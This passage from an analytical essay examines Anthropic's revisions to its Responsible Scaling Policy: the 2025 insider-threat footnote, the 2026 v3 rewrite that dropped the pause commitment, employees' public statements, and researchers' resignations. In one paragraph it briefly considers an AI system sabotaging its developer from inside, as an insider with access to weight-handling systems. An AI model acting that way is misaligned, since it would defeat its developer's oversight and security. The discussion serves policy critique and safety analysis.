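Theft could well be part of it, since a hostile or less careful company could use a stolen model of this kind to speed up its own research. The outside researcher guessed that such a model would already make AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. ASL-3 security would also have to suffice for everything up to the next research threshold, which Anthropic defined as a roughly 1,000-fold rise in effective compute in one year, compared with an average of about 35-fold between 2018 and 2024. The researcher thought this might mean relying on ASL-3 security until AI was speeding up research about fivefold,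 and found this half of Anthropic's argument much harder to accept than the half about weapons.

Another difficulty with the sabotage argument is that the threat Anthropic describes is arguably a reason to keep measures against insiders in the standard. An AI system that sabotages its developer from inside is itself a kind of insider, and in a company that uses AI agents for research it may well have access to the systems that process weights. Measures that restrain a dishonest engineer, such as a second person's approval or mandatory code review, would often restrain the AI too.

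None of this affected the launch directly. An Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against the research threshold and the higher weapons threshold, and that it had reached neither. The employee called both ASL-4 thresholds. Other commenters pointed out that the research threshold required only the ASL-3 Security Standard, so crossing it would not trigger stronger protection against theft. The employee agreed that the terminology was confusing. If an employee defending the policy in public could misread which level applied, colleagues could plausibly have missed the effect of a footnote.

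### Late, quiet and of unknown size

The outside researcher objected partly to how Anthropic made the change. Anthropic had changed the standard just before it had to meet it, had not drawn attention to the change, and had not said how many employees the change exempted.

The charge of lateness is correct. "Quietly" is fairer if it means that Anthropic gave the change little emphasis than if it means that Anthropic hid it. Anthropic listed the revision on its updates page, posted a copy with the changes marked and published its reasons, and the researcher gave it credit for this. But it called the revision "minor", which is hard to defend without knowing how many people the exemption covered. In its launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic promised to keep improving "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". Readers who knew about the footnote could take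 this as an admission that such mitigations were incomplete, but others would see it as routine language about security.

The revision took away one of the simplest tests employees could use to judge Anthropic's compliance. The researcher argued that staff who understand security can assess a company's defenses quite well by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. Under the old text, an engineer who saw an easy way to do it had evidence that Anthropic was falling short. Under the new text, the same discovery is not evidence either way if the engineer has the relevant access. The researcher added that complaints also become harder to explain to colleagues.

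A temporary drop in security for Claude Opus 4 did not seem like a very big deal to the researcher, and other AI companies had made weaker security commitments. The researcher worried more about how little outsiders could see and what would happen when the stakes were higher.

Nobody in the thread replied on Anthropic's behalf. One participant explained that stricter protection against insiders might require a randomly chosen colleague to inspect the code and commands in detail each time a researcher wanted to do something unusual with the weights. The offices might also have to work without internet access. Most of this burden would fall on research staff, so many employees may have been glad that the stricter standard was dropped.

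### What employees said later

No Anthropic employee is on record as having objected to the change or asked for it. The most revealing comments came six months later, in an argument about a slightly different issue.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy. The ASL-3 Security Standard covered corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hosted Claude in their data centers, so an espionage team at one of them, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to machines holding Claude's weights. Habryka thought such a team could extract the weights without too much difficulty. He put the chance of an attempt at about 6% over the following year for the three companies together, but the policy did not exclude attackers merely because they were unlikely to try.

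Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton then added privately that the May update dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky also wrote that the update put the scenario out of scope.

This defense works only if an executive at Google or Amazon counts as an "insider" at Anthropic. Habryka objected that Karnofsky's reading of the word was idiosyncratic, having asked somewhere between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity. Karnofsky cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support him. Another participant searched RAND's report on securing model weights, which version 2.2 lists among its guidance, and found that it almost always used the term for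 a company's own employees. The participant also found, more awkwardly for Anthropic, that RAND names reducing insider threats as a key goal of its third security level.

Karnofsky's position narrowed during the exchange. He said he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with *authorized* access to the weights, which is not what the footnote says. He was not sure why the footnote was worded that way, "even after asking around". He later said he thought the standard did, after all, cover partner companies' staff who had physical access to the machines but no authorization. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said he did not know all the details and that the judgment was not his to make.

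This negative evidence is the best available about who wrote the change. Karnofsky had worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, with the policy as his main focus. If he could not find out in November why colleagues had chosen the wording in May, the footnote probably did not come from a wide internal debate. Perhaps a few people in security or legal roles drafted it, and they may have had a clear reason that nobody wrote down.

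Karnofsky also wrote that his concern about models at this level was mainly with individual terrorists and small groups, and that the security needed against them was the kind that "screens off most opportunistic attackers". Anthropic defined the lower, ASL-2 standard in almost exactly those terms, so he seems to have thought that the weapons threat called for less security than even the amended policy required. He promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version, which turned out to be the full rewrite.

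Habryka wrote that he had long considered Anthropic's security promises unrealistic, and that "people around Anthropic" had objected that security was important enough to justify them. He did not say whether any of these people were employees or had discussed insiders in particular.

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote more directly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* about the disagreement, saying there had been confusion within the company about the aim of ASL-3 security. Some people believed it was to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, while others believed in a lower aim that did not cover such employees. He thought the higher aim would have been unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the lower one even without its limits on outgoing data, one of the main measures it had built.

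He did not date this confusion or name anyone on either side. Some of it may have come after the revision, but most probably came before May 2025, since the new footnote plainly answers the question. If so, some employees were working toward a standard that the company then gave up. They had the better reading of the old text, which, among people with authorized access, excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. They may have argued for keeping the standard or been relieved that it was dropped.

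Version 2.2 gave staff one formal opportunity to comment around this time. Before applying the standard, Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report explaining how it met each requirement, and to seek feedback on it from internal teams with knowledge of the work. A security engineer reviewing a draft could have pointed out that the company was not protected against employees with access, and that could have led to the revision. Staff would then have influenced the weakening of the standard by being honest about the company's defenses. This is only a possibility, because Anthropic has not explained how the issue arose.

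### What the dates can show

The dates show that Anthropic applied the narrower standard on the day it released Claude Opus 4. The company had been preparing to activate ASL-3 for some time, so the people who approved the revision almost certainly knew it was about to do so. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose changes to the policy, also decided whether the company met the revised standard.

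Karnofsky's later account makes it much more likely that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, which the dates alone do not show. He called protection against employees with authorized access an unrealistic goal for the time the company had, and the old text appears to have required protection against nearly all such employees. Together, these suggest that on 22 May Anthropic could not have honestly certified that it met the standard as written on 13 May. Karnofsky did not say so himself, and he may have thought that the old footnote never required so much.

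It is a separate question whether Anthropic changed the footnote in order to release the model. A company can discover that a rule is badly drafted when it first has to apply it, and fix it for that reason. But Anthropic could have kept the rule and delayed the release, or used interim measures and said so. It chose the option that was least burdensome for it, and did not mention the launch in its published reasons.

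The possibility that Anthropic broke the policy before 14 May is more serious. The duty to apply ASL-3 security began when the company could no longer show that the model was far enough below the threshold, not on release day. Anthropic planned to finish testing for this within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. Unless it concluded that it could no longer show this only in the last eight days before the launch, the older, wider standard applied to Claude Opus 4 for at least a short time.

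The outside researcher listed several ways in which Anthropic could still have complied. It might have had temporary protections that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep. It might have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new text took effect. The policy allowed such interim measures, and gave the example of moving the weights to a single-purpose, isolated network. Or Anthropic might have decided only after 14 May that it could not rule out the threshold, which the researcher thought would be worse if it had delayed the tests until the standard was lower. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the date of that decision and describing how it stored the weights between then and 14 May.

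## How those who drafted the 2026 rewrite describe it

Holden Karnofsky publicly accepted "significant responsibility" for the February 2026 rewrite in a long essay published the day it took effect. He wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year and had led the work on the new policy. This is the best-documented case of an employee influencing the policy, and he pushed to loosen it. Nobody has publicly taken credit for the insider-threat footnote of May 2025.

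His success is weak evidence about what an engineer or researcher elsewhere in the company could do, because his position was unusual. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop and promote the general idea of responsible scaling policies. About a year after Anthropic adopted its own, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it, and he joined full-time in January 2025. He reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who can formally propose a revision.

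### What he thinks the old policy achieved

Karnofsky's clearest example of success is protection against jailbreaks that would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers prioritized classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy pressed the company to resist jailbreaks. Getting these filters to work across the company took much more coordination. Engineers had to build them into the systems that run Claude and keep their cost down. Other teams had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have made this a priority, and the protection would have been weak.

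He was unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he had mixed feelings about the policy's effect on security. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how much data could leave its network. He worried that the company had neglected duller improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

Karnofsky was more positive about the Safeguards Report of May 2025, which he helped write. Gathering the information in one place showed the company where its protections were weakest. Afterwards, when colleagues considered changing the filters, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He liked this kind of pressure because it discouraged changes that raised the risk without forbidding them. Anthropic describes the report as a prototype for the Risk Reports in version 3.0.

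### Where he thinks it went wrong

Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would, within two years, reach the higher thresholds, which called for protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to have that protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

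He thought this was already doing harm. Planning for ASL-4 lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 work because its goals were so daunting and abstract. Teams also had to either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

Karnofsky also worried about the effect on risk assessment. Everyone involved knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could do the company extreme damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

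This is some of the most valuable testimony in the essay, because it comes from someone who was present and it does not flatter his employer. It also makes Anthropic's assessments under the old policy somewhat harder to trust, including its view two weeks before the rewrite that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold.

But Anthropic could equally have responded to the pressure by keeping the consequences of crossing a threshold and letting outside reviewers decide whether a model had crossed it. Karnofsky favored outside review but was wary of requiring it early, because a reviewer could unfairly damage the company by giving opinions on private information that Anthropic could not discuss in public. Suitable reviewers were also scarce, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and might become major donors to them. He conceded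 that the threshold for requiring review should ideally have been somewhat lower, and said the drafters had spent their limited time on other things.

Dropping the pause commitment also left some of the pressure in place. A Risk Report that described a model as dangerous could still alarm customers and investors, though it would hurt Anthropic less than a required pause would.

### Why he opposed a promise to pause

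Karnofsky did not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this, and he did not want Anthropic to be the exception. His reasons depended heavily on what he calls the "grey zone", a period that may be long, in which a company cannot show that its models are safe but cannot yet convince anyone else that they are dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position on biological weapons since May 2025. He expected that stopping work then would have made Anthropic look deluded and made it easier for its rivals to raise money and hire. He added that a company winning a race is better placed to propose a draw than one that has dropped out.

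He did not rule out pausing. He had a private document describing circumstances in which a unilateral pause might be right, including some where pausing would help raise the alarm. Those circumstances depended on the political climate and on how convincing the evidence was, and he had very little confidence that he could turn them into a rule.

Karnofsky's broader objection was to making firm promises about a technology that changes so quickly. Such promises can guard against bad decisions later, but badly chosen ones make good decisions harder. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose, or come to resent safety work in general. He wanted the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He wrote that much of the work the policy created fell on employees who cared about safety and might have had better uses for their time. Some of the staff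 most concerned about risk may therefore have had their own reasons to want the old rules gone.

Several readers thought Karnofsky was ignoring Anthropic's part in shaping the political climate. One commenter argued that Dario Amodei should tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, since he had often dismissed the idea in his essays. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly complained that if Anthropic changed its plan because nobody else was willing to slow down, its leaders should have spent years loudly calling on others to do so. Karnofsky agreed that AI safety could not be left to the companies, and hoped regulators might draw this conclusion from the rewrite. It is hard to see why a policy change would persuade them more readily than a direct appeal.

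He also considered a less drastic option, in which Anthropic would draft the new policy but keep it in reserve until it needed to invoke the old exception for competitors. He admitted that this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it mainly because teams would have had two incompatible plans to work from, and because he expected nobody to react when Anthropic invoked the exception. Other companies would then learn that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

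### His record and his interests

Readers disputed whether Karnofsky had changed his mind. One pointed to his earlier report on "if-then commitments", in which he described companies promising to delay development if safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such promises to work mainly by leading to regulation, and that he had generally discussed exceptions to them. The report did suggest an exception for cases where a rival without equivalent commitments was close to building more capable models. METR's original proposal had a similar exception, but required a company using it to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

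Two people with different views of the rewrite accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent. Oliver Habryka, who considered the rewrite a broken promise, wrote that Karnofsky had always been clear with him about how firm the policy was, unlike other Anthropic employees who had told him it was binding. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the rewrite, said much the same.

Karnofsky admitted to some misjudgments. When he promoted these policies in 2023, he assumed that companies would push back on requirements they could not meet. He had not expected people to treat the policies as hard promises that would be very difficult to revise, and said that if he had, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version.

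Karnofsky also has a large personal interest in the company. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. One commenter under the essay was astonished that readers had discussed the rewrite at such length without mentioning the money. The commenter expected both Dario Amodei and, through his wife, Karnofsky to become billionaires when Anthropic went public.

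The objection is fair. It applies most to Karnofsky's claim that a pause would hurt Anthropic a great deal and do little for safety, which is a matter of judgment and happens to favor his family's finances. It applies less to his account of events, since he gained little by announcing that he had spent a year trying to remove a popular safety commitment. He wrote that outside reviewers of Risk Reports should have no equity in Anthropic and no other connection that could look like a conflict of interest, a standard that would disqualify him from reviewing the rewrite.

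### What the company's leaders said

In its announcement, Anthropic blamed unclear tests, politics and the difficulty of the higher requirements. It had hoped that the world would clearly see the danger by the time it reached the higher thresholds, and that governments would help with the safeguards it could not manage alone.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, put more weight on competition. TIME interviewed him for a story published on the same day as the policy. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as saying that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Mowshowitz, Kaplan also told the magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that he did not think the company was making any kind of U-turn. TIME reported that the board approved the change unanimously.

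Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the rewrite eight months later, in a reply on X on 21 October 2026 to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticized Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked draft of its AI bill. He listed nine of the company's actions that troubled him, and the fifth was the rewrite, version 3.0. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei offered nine decisions of his own that had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he agreed Anthropic could have handled three of the items on Calvin's list better. The rewrite was not one of the three, and he defended it as necessary for flexibility.

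These explanations overlap but differ. Karnofsky wrote that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. He said that high risk from current models had not prompted the change, and neither had a recent loss of hope in regulation. He had given up on sufficient regulation some time before. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, gave an explanation closer to the company's, writing that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Karnofsky noted the difference himself, describing the announcement as the leadership's account and the essay as his own, and thought both were honest.

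The sharpest disagreement is about competitors. Williams and Freund read Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but being careful alone puts a company at a disadvantage. Karnofsky disagreed that the race to build powerful AI was like this. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Mutual promises between developers might eventually make a pause commitment workable again if the race is a collective action problem, but if Karnofsky is right, only governments could bring about a general slowdown.

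He therefore thought the benefits and drawbacks of the appendix on competitors were both "pretty low", and described it as a statement of intentions. The appendix contains the only duties to delay that remain after the rewrite.

Kaplan and Karnofsky also described the size of the change differently. Kaplan denied that it was a U-turn. Karnofsky, whose description is closer to the policy texts, said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from implied promises to pause. He accepted that the original policy had given people the impression of a firm commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

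Amodei's defense is harder to assess because flexibility can serve many purposes. In the same reply, he wrote that Anthropic's strategy for many years had been a "race to the top", in which it raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He thought this worked much better for a company at the frontier of AI. A rule that could stop Anthropic for years would conflict with that strategy. But given how long he said Anthropic had held the strategy, the conflict presumably already existed in 2023, when the company made the pause commitment.

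His best evidence was the company's conduct since the rewrite. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month it dropped the commitment. Until June it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense, while it prepared stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that this had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". As in the later November pause, Anthropic made a real sacrifice that no general rule required, but it held back only the general release.

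Karnofsky's account says he had been asking for the rewrite for a year, which makes it less likely that Anthropic undertook it in a hurry to avoid assessing the Mythos models under the old policy. The prospect of assessing them could still have affected when the company finished. Karnofsky wrote that he wanted to avoid changing the policy at "the last possible moment", and that this moment might come relatively soon.

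### Signs of debate among the staff

Drake Thomas gives the fullest description of what employees knew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the rewrite, had asked when Anthropic decided that its commitments depended on a favorable environment, and whether it had told the staff. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas wrote that Anthropic had not decided this at any single moment. He said he knew of early discussion of something like version 3.0 that was widely accessible to staff in January 2025, and that drafts quite similar to the final text had been even more visible for at least the previous three months.

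That makes it unlikely that the drafters kept the plan from staff until the end. It also suggests that Karnofsky did not start the discussion alone, because he says he first pushed for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after the earliest discussion Thomas mentions.

Employees could have used this access to object, and Karnofsky records disagreement, or at least doubt, among them on one subject. He describes "a fair amount of discussion", particularly inside Anthropic, about whether the Frontier Safety Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments once the company no longer promised to delay development until it met its goals.

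Karnofsky was fairly optimistic about the Roadmap, though not confident that it would work. He thought the old policy had worked mostly because everyone knew that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it, so anyone who endangered the goal met resistance. He expected that under the Roadmap, a team that missed a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and get worse performance reviews. He acknowledged that this was a weaker threat than having to stop training models, but he hoped that more realistic goals would make up for it, much as a runner does better trying to beat a personal best than a world record.

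Anthropic promised in the new policy to try not to make Roadmap goals less ambitious merely because it could not carry them out. The promise would be a natural response to colleagues who feared the Roadmap was too weak, but Karnofsky did not say that anyone had asked for it.

He also wrote that many people who gave private feedback on previews of the policy asked why Anthropic had not explained the change differently, and worried that some audience would take the wrong message from it. He did not say how many of them worked at the company. He said people commonly accepted the rewrite reluctantly and felt sad about it. Since he published this on the same day as the policy, he must have based it largely on the reactions of people who already knew about the change.

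When Thomas read the drafts, he too felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version, with its crisp thresholds and concrete safeguards. But he thought the original approach was a bad way to set safety policy and version 3.0 was a substantial improvement. He said he could name three significant complaints about the new text, but he did not list them.

None of these accounts identifies a sentence that Anthropic changed because an employee objected. Karnofsky comes closest when he says that, for each goal in the Roadmap, he and his colleagues asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it was achievable. The staff responsible for the work could therefore affect what Anthropic promised to attempt. Their answers might have led the drafters to choose an easier goal or to keep a hard one that a team believed it could meet.

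The known debate was about how strong the Roadmap would be and how to present the change. No one involved has described an argument over whether to keep the pause commitment, although one could easily have taken place. Karnofsky and Thomas, who have described the process in the most detail, both supported its outcome.

### Why it took a year

Karnofsky called the revision "a very long and effortful process". He wished it had gone much faster and wanted future revisions to meet somewhat less friction. These remarks may suggest, but do not establish, that employees fought the change and held it up for a year.

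The word "friction" does not establish that, because it could mean objections, slow approvals or a lot of work. Karnofsky also had a reason to stress the difficulty. He was answering readers who asked what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could revise it at any time, and describing a long struggle helped him answer them. Thomas independently described drafts that "took ages to ship", so the process probably was slow, but he did not explain why either.

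| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins full-time; staff can already follow early discussion of a similar policy |
| February 2025 | Karnofsky first pushes for the rewrite |
| March to May 2025 | Anthropic makes two smaller revisions, activates ASL-3 protections and writes its Safeguards Report |
| By about late November 2025 | Drafts close to the final text are widely visible to staff |
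| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes the policy, with the first Roadmap and Risk Report |

The formal procedure explains some of the delay, but probably not most of it. The board, which had to approve the rewrite, was incomplete in the early months. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic listed only four directors, although it had told TIME that the trust would appoint three of five by November 2024. However, Anthropic later took versions 3.1 to 3.4 through the same procedure in less than five months. Directors and trustees would naturally spend longer on a full rewrite, and they may have discussed it long before they voted. But Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently", so the changes did not wait months for publication after the vote.

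The amount of work is a better explanation. For the first few months, the people who understood the policy best were also preparing Anthropic to meet it. Karnofsky advised teams on ASL-3 and worked on the Safeguards Report. The drafters then had to write recommendations for the whole industry, design a new public reporting system, and agree on goals with the teams that would carry them out. Even after a year, they had not refined the threshold for outside review as much as Karnofsky wanted.

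Disagreement may have added to this, though not necessarily among ordinary staff. Karnofsky needed to persuade the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive before anyone could formally propose the change, and either may have hesitated for several months. Karnofsky could largely settle the matter by saying when they agreed to the rewrite and what happened next.

Whatever caused the delay, it meant that the old rules still applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite. Those rules required the company to have ASL-3 protections in place. He believes Anthropic would not have become so good at resisting jailbreaks without something very like the old policy. If he had persuaded his colleagues within a few weeks, the company might still have finished the protections, since work on them was well under way, but it would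 have been freer to release the model before they were ready.

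## What employees have said in public, and who resigned

Before 2026, Anthropic employees often told outsiders that the Responsible Scaling Policy was a firm promise. When the company dropped the pause commitment, the employees who commented publicly mostly defended the change, though at least one regretted how he and his colleagues had described the old policy. Two researchers resigned in 2026 with public warnings, but there is no sign that either was objecting to a revision.

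### What employees told outsiders before 2026

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who helped draft the first version of the policy, has left the clearest record. In October 2023, when campaigners were calling for a general pause in AI development, he defended responsible scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He welcomed the campaigners' pressure but thought they lacked a coherent proposal, and he argued that good scaling policies were an effective way to bring about a pause.

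In an online discussion the same year, someone complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to continue. Hubinger replied that the critic had evidently not read the policy, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". He wrote that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted Anthropic's commitment to pause whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the required safety procedures. He added that the security requirements could trigger a pause on their own, and that Anthropic had promised to set the conditions for stopping after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another Anthropic employee, marked his agreement with Hubinger's comment.

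Anthropic has since dropped the promise about the level after ASL-3, narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard and removed the general pause commitment.

Oliver Habryka says Hubinger's reply was typical. Mowshowitz quotes Habryka's recollection that employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not give in to the sirens. Habryka had originally been asking about an earlier, vaguer promise not to push forward the state of AI capabilities, which he believed Anthropic had broken. Many employees disagreed, but they told him that the policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to its thresholds.

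Employees also told Habryka that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He answered that this level of security was unachievable and that Anthropic would probably change the ASL-4 standard before it had to meet it. According to Habryka, almost every employee he spoke to dismissed this. Many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, one of the company's security chiefs, saying Clinton believed Anthropic was on track.

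Habryka's prediction was correct. His account of the conversations is harder to check, because he is a critic recalling private remarks and he names few of the speakers. But another critic, Ruben Bloom, recalls something similar. He says that Anthropic employees justified their work to him in 2022 by saying the company would not push the frontier, and that the policy later replaced this as the main reason to trust the company. The best corroboration comes from Drake Thomas, who supports version 3.0 but wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be.

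### The dispute over Hubinger's words

In 2026, Hubinger objected to Habryka's use of the old exchange. He said he had been answering a claim that the text was unclear. He maintained that it was clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a different question. He also said he had always been clear that these policies would work mainly by leading to regulation. He now considered that outcome extremely unlikely and thought people should place less weight on the approach.

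Habryka replied that the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and that a company hasn't answered that question if it can rewrite the conditions whenever its leaders dislike the result. He compared such a company to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them all.

Habryka's argument is stronger. The critic wanted to predict what Anthropic would do, and Hubinger's answer would have led a reasonable reader to expect a pause. Mowshowitz adds that Hubinger had predicted the commitments might well force Anthropic to pause at some point. He and Habryka set up a public prediction market on this, and by April 2026 it put the chance of a pause near zero. Habryka points out that the market's rules made no exception for changes to the policy. Thomas, however, thought Habryka had taken the quotation out of context,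 though he expected that some employees had dismissed critics in this way.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted that the complaints were probably partly true. But he was surprised at how few people had specified who promised what, or who had made important plans because of those promises. He had mostly seen the one quotation from Hubinger, and could not recall encountering such promises himself. His request for specifics is reasonable, but his own memory is weaker evidence because he joined the staff only in January 2025, after most of the relevant conversations.

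Employees who had staked their reputations on the old commitment had a reason to resist its removal. Robert Long, a commentator, argued that anyone who had called it a commitment should have fought the change, or should now admit that the company had decided to break its word. Hubinger has not said publicly that he fought it. Habryka thought these employees "almost certainly" took part in the decision to change the policy. He believed they were too senior for anyone to have deceived them, since they had drafted the policy themselves. He was guessing from their seniority.

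### How staff defended version 3.0

Hatfield-Dodds argued most directly that the rewrite broke no promise. He had said that one of his red lines for Anthropic was a severe or willful violation of the policy, or misleading the public about it. When a reader asked why version 3.0 did not cross that line, he answered that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions".

He said he would count it as a violation if Anthropic justified a risky decision by pointing to its competitors without getting approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or if it ignored its remaining duty to delay when it was clearly in the lead. His other examples were knowingly misleading readers of a Risk Report, hiding too much from outside reviewers, and retaliating against someone who reported noncompliance.

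The reader asked why it should matter so much that Anthropic formally changed a rule in advance, if it was predictably going to change the rule once it became too burdensome. Hatfield-Dodds rejected the premise. He said he objected to version 2 because following it would not have led to good outcomes, however burdensome it was. Governments had done less about catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024 than he had hoped, and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. He thought version 3.0 was the better response in those circumstances.

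He is right that Anthropic followed its own procedure for amending the policy. But another reader pressed him on the second half of his red line. This reader thought most people had taken the commitment to mean that Anthropic would not release dangerous systems, rather than that it would publicly change its mind before releasing them. Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but did not, which the reader considered a way of misleading the public. Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a firm commitment supports this objection.

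Hatfield-Dodds also described how an employee might influence the next revision. He said that if readers sent him concrete suggestions for improving the policy and he agreed with them, he would argue for them inside the company. He did not give an example of a change that he or anyone else had obtained this way.

Sam Bowman, another employee, defended the rewrite more cautiously. He endorsed a comment that voluntary commitments to slow down were a nice idea in 2024, when they might have been small steps toward an international agreement, but that this was no longer plausible. Bowman said Anthropic was trying to work out which firm commitments would have the most effect in a less promising environment. He thought the new ones still had "some heft", particularly because outsiders could verify more of what the company disclosed. Habryka objected that a company cannot experiment with firm commitments,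 because trying out different ones means they are not firm.

### What Thomas regretted

Thomas was more critical of the company's conduct and his own. He wrote that presenting the early commitments as so firm "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and he counted himself among the employees who had acted poorly. He accepted that the policy had helped recruit people who cared about safety, but thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He regretted it to the extent that he was responsible. He also recalled being fairly open about his view that Anthropic was unlikely to pause alone.

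Thomas did not think the company had kept its real position secret. No version of the policy explained what a "commitment" meant in a document that Anthropic expected to amend, and the early versions left some of the most important questions open. Employees filled the gaps with their sense of what the drafters had intended, how the company had handled earlier cases, and what would be a reasonable way to reduce risk. On this account, employees could sincerely have disagreed about how binding the policy was. That would explain why Habryka heard strong claims about it from many employees and, as he acknowledges, consistently weaker ones from Karnofsky.

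It also makes it harder to tell who lost the argument over version 3.0. Employees who had always read the policy as a statement of current plans would have had little to object to, while those who had read it as a binding promise might have felt betrayed. No current employee appears to have said so in public. Thomas came closest when he said he felt grief for the spirit of the first version, but he still preferred the new text. He regretted how he and others had described the old policy, not the decision to replace it.

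### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February 2026, fifteen days before version 3.0 of the policy took effect. According to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*, he wrote in a letter posted on X that the world was in peril, and listed several connected global crises, including AI and bioweapons. He planned to study poetry and devote himself to what he called courageous speech. Müller (2026), in *The world is in peril*, portrayed him as leaving because he could not reconcile his work with his values.

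None of the reasons reported from Sharma's letter concerns the policy, though the timing of his resignation invites suspicion. He could well have known about the rewrite, since staff could already see drafts and he would have had good reason to read one as a researcher in charge of safeguards. But he could also have left because he believed that the world faces many crises at once, without disagreeing with any particular company decision.

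Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI who resigned the same week, was more specific than Sharma. In an essay for *The New York Times*, she wrote that she had left on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. If Sharma had wanted readers to connect his resignation with the pause commitment, he could have said something similar, at least after Anthropic announced the change. Confidentiality may have prevented him from mentioning the drafts before then. His departure is therefore very weak evidence of opposition to version 3.0, and no evidence that such opposition changed it.

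### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Far more people noticed when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Coxon, 27, researched pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were caught in a race, because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though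 he did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should decide on their own whether to build such systems.

None of this is about a revision. Coxon is also unlikely to have influenced the major revisions. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he joined more than two months after version 3.0 took effect and about a year after the insider-threat change. He was probably there for versions 3.3 and 3.4, but he is not reported to have commented on either.

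Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that pressure to race might in future lead the company to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He added that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing on.

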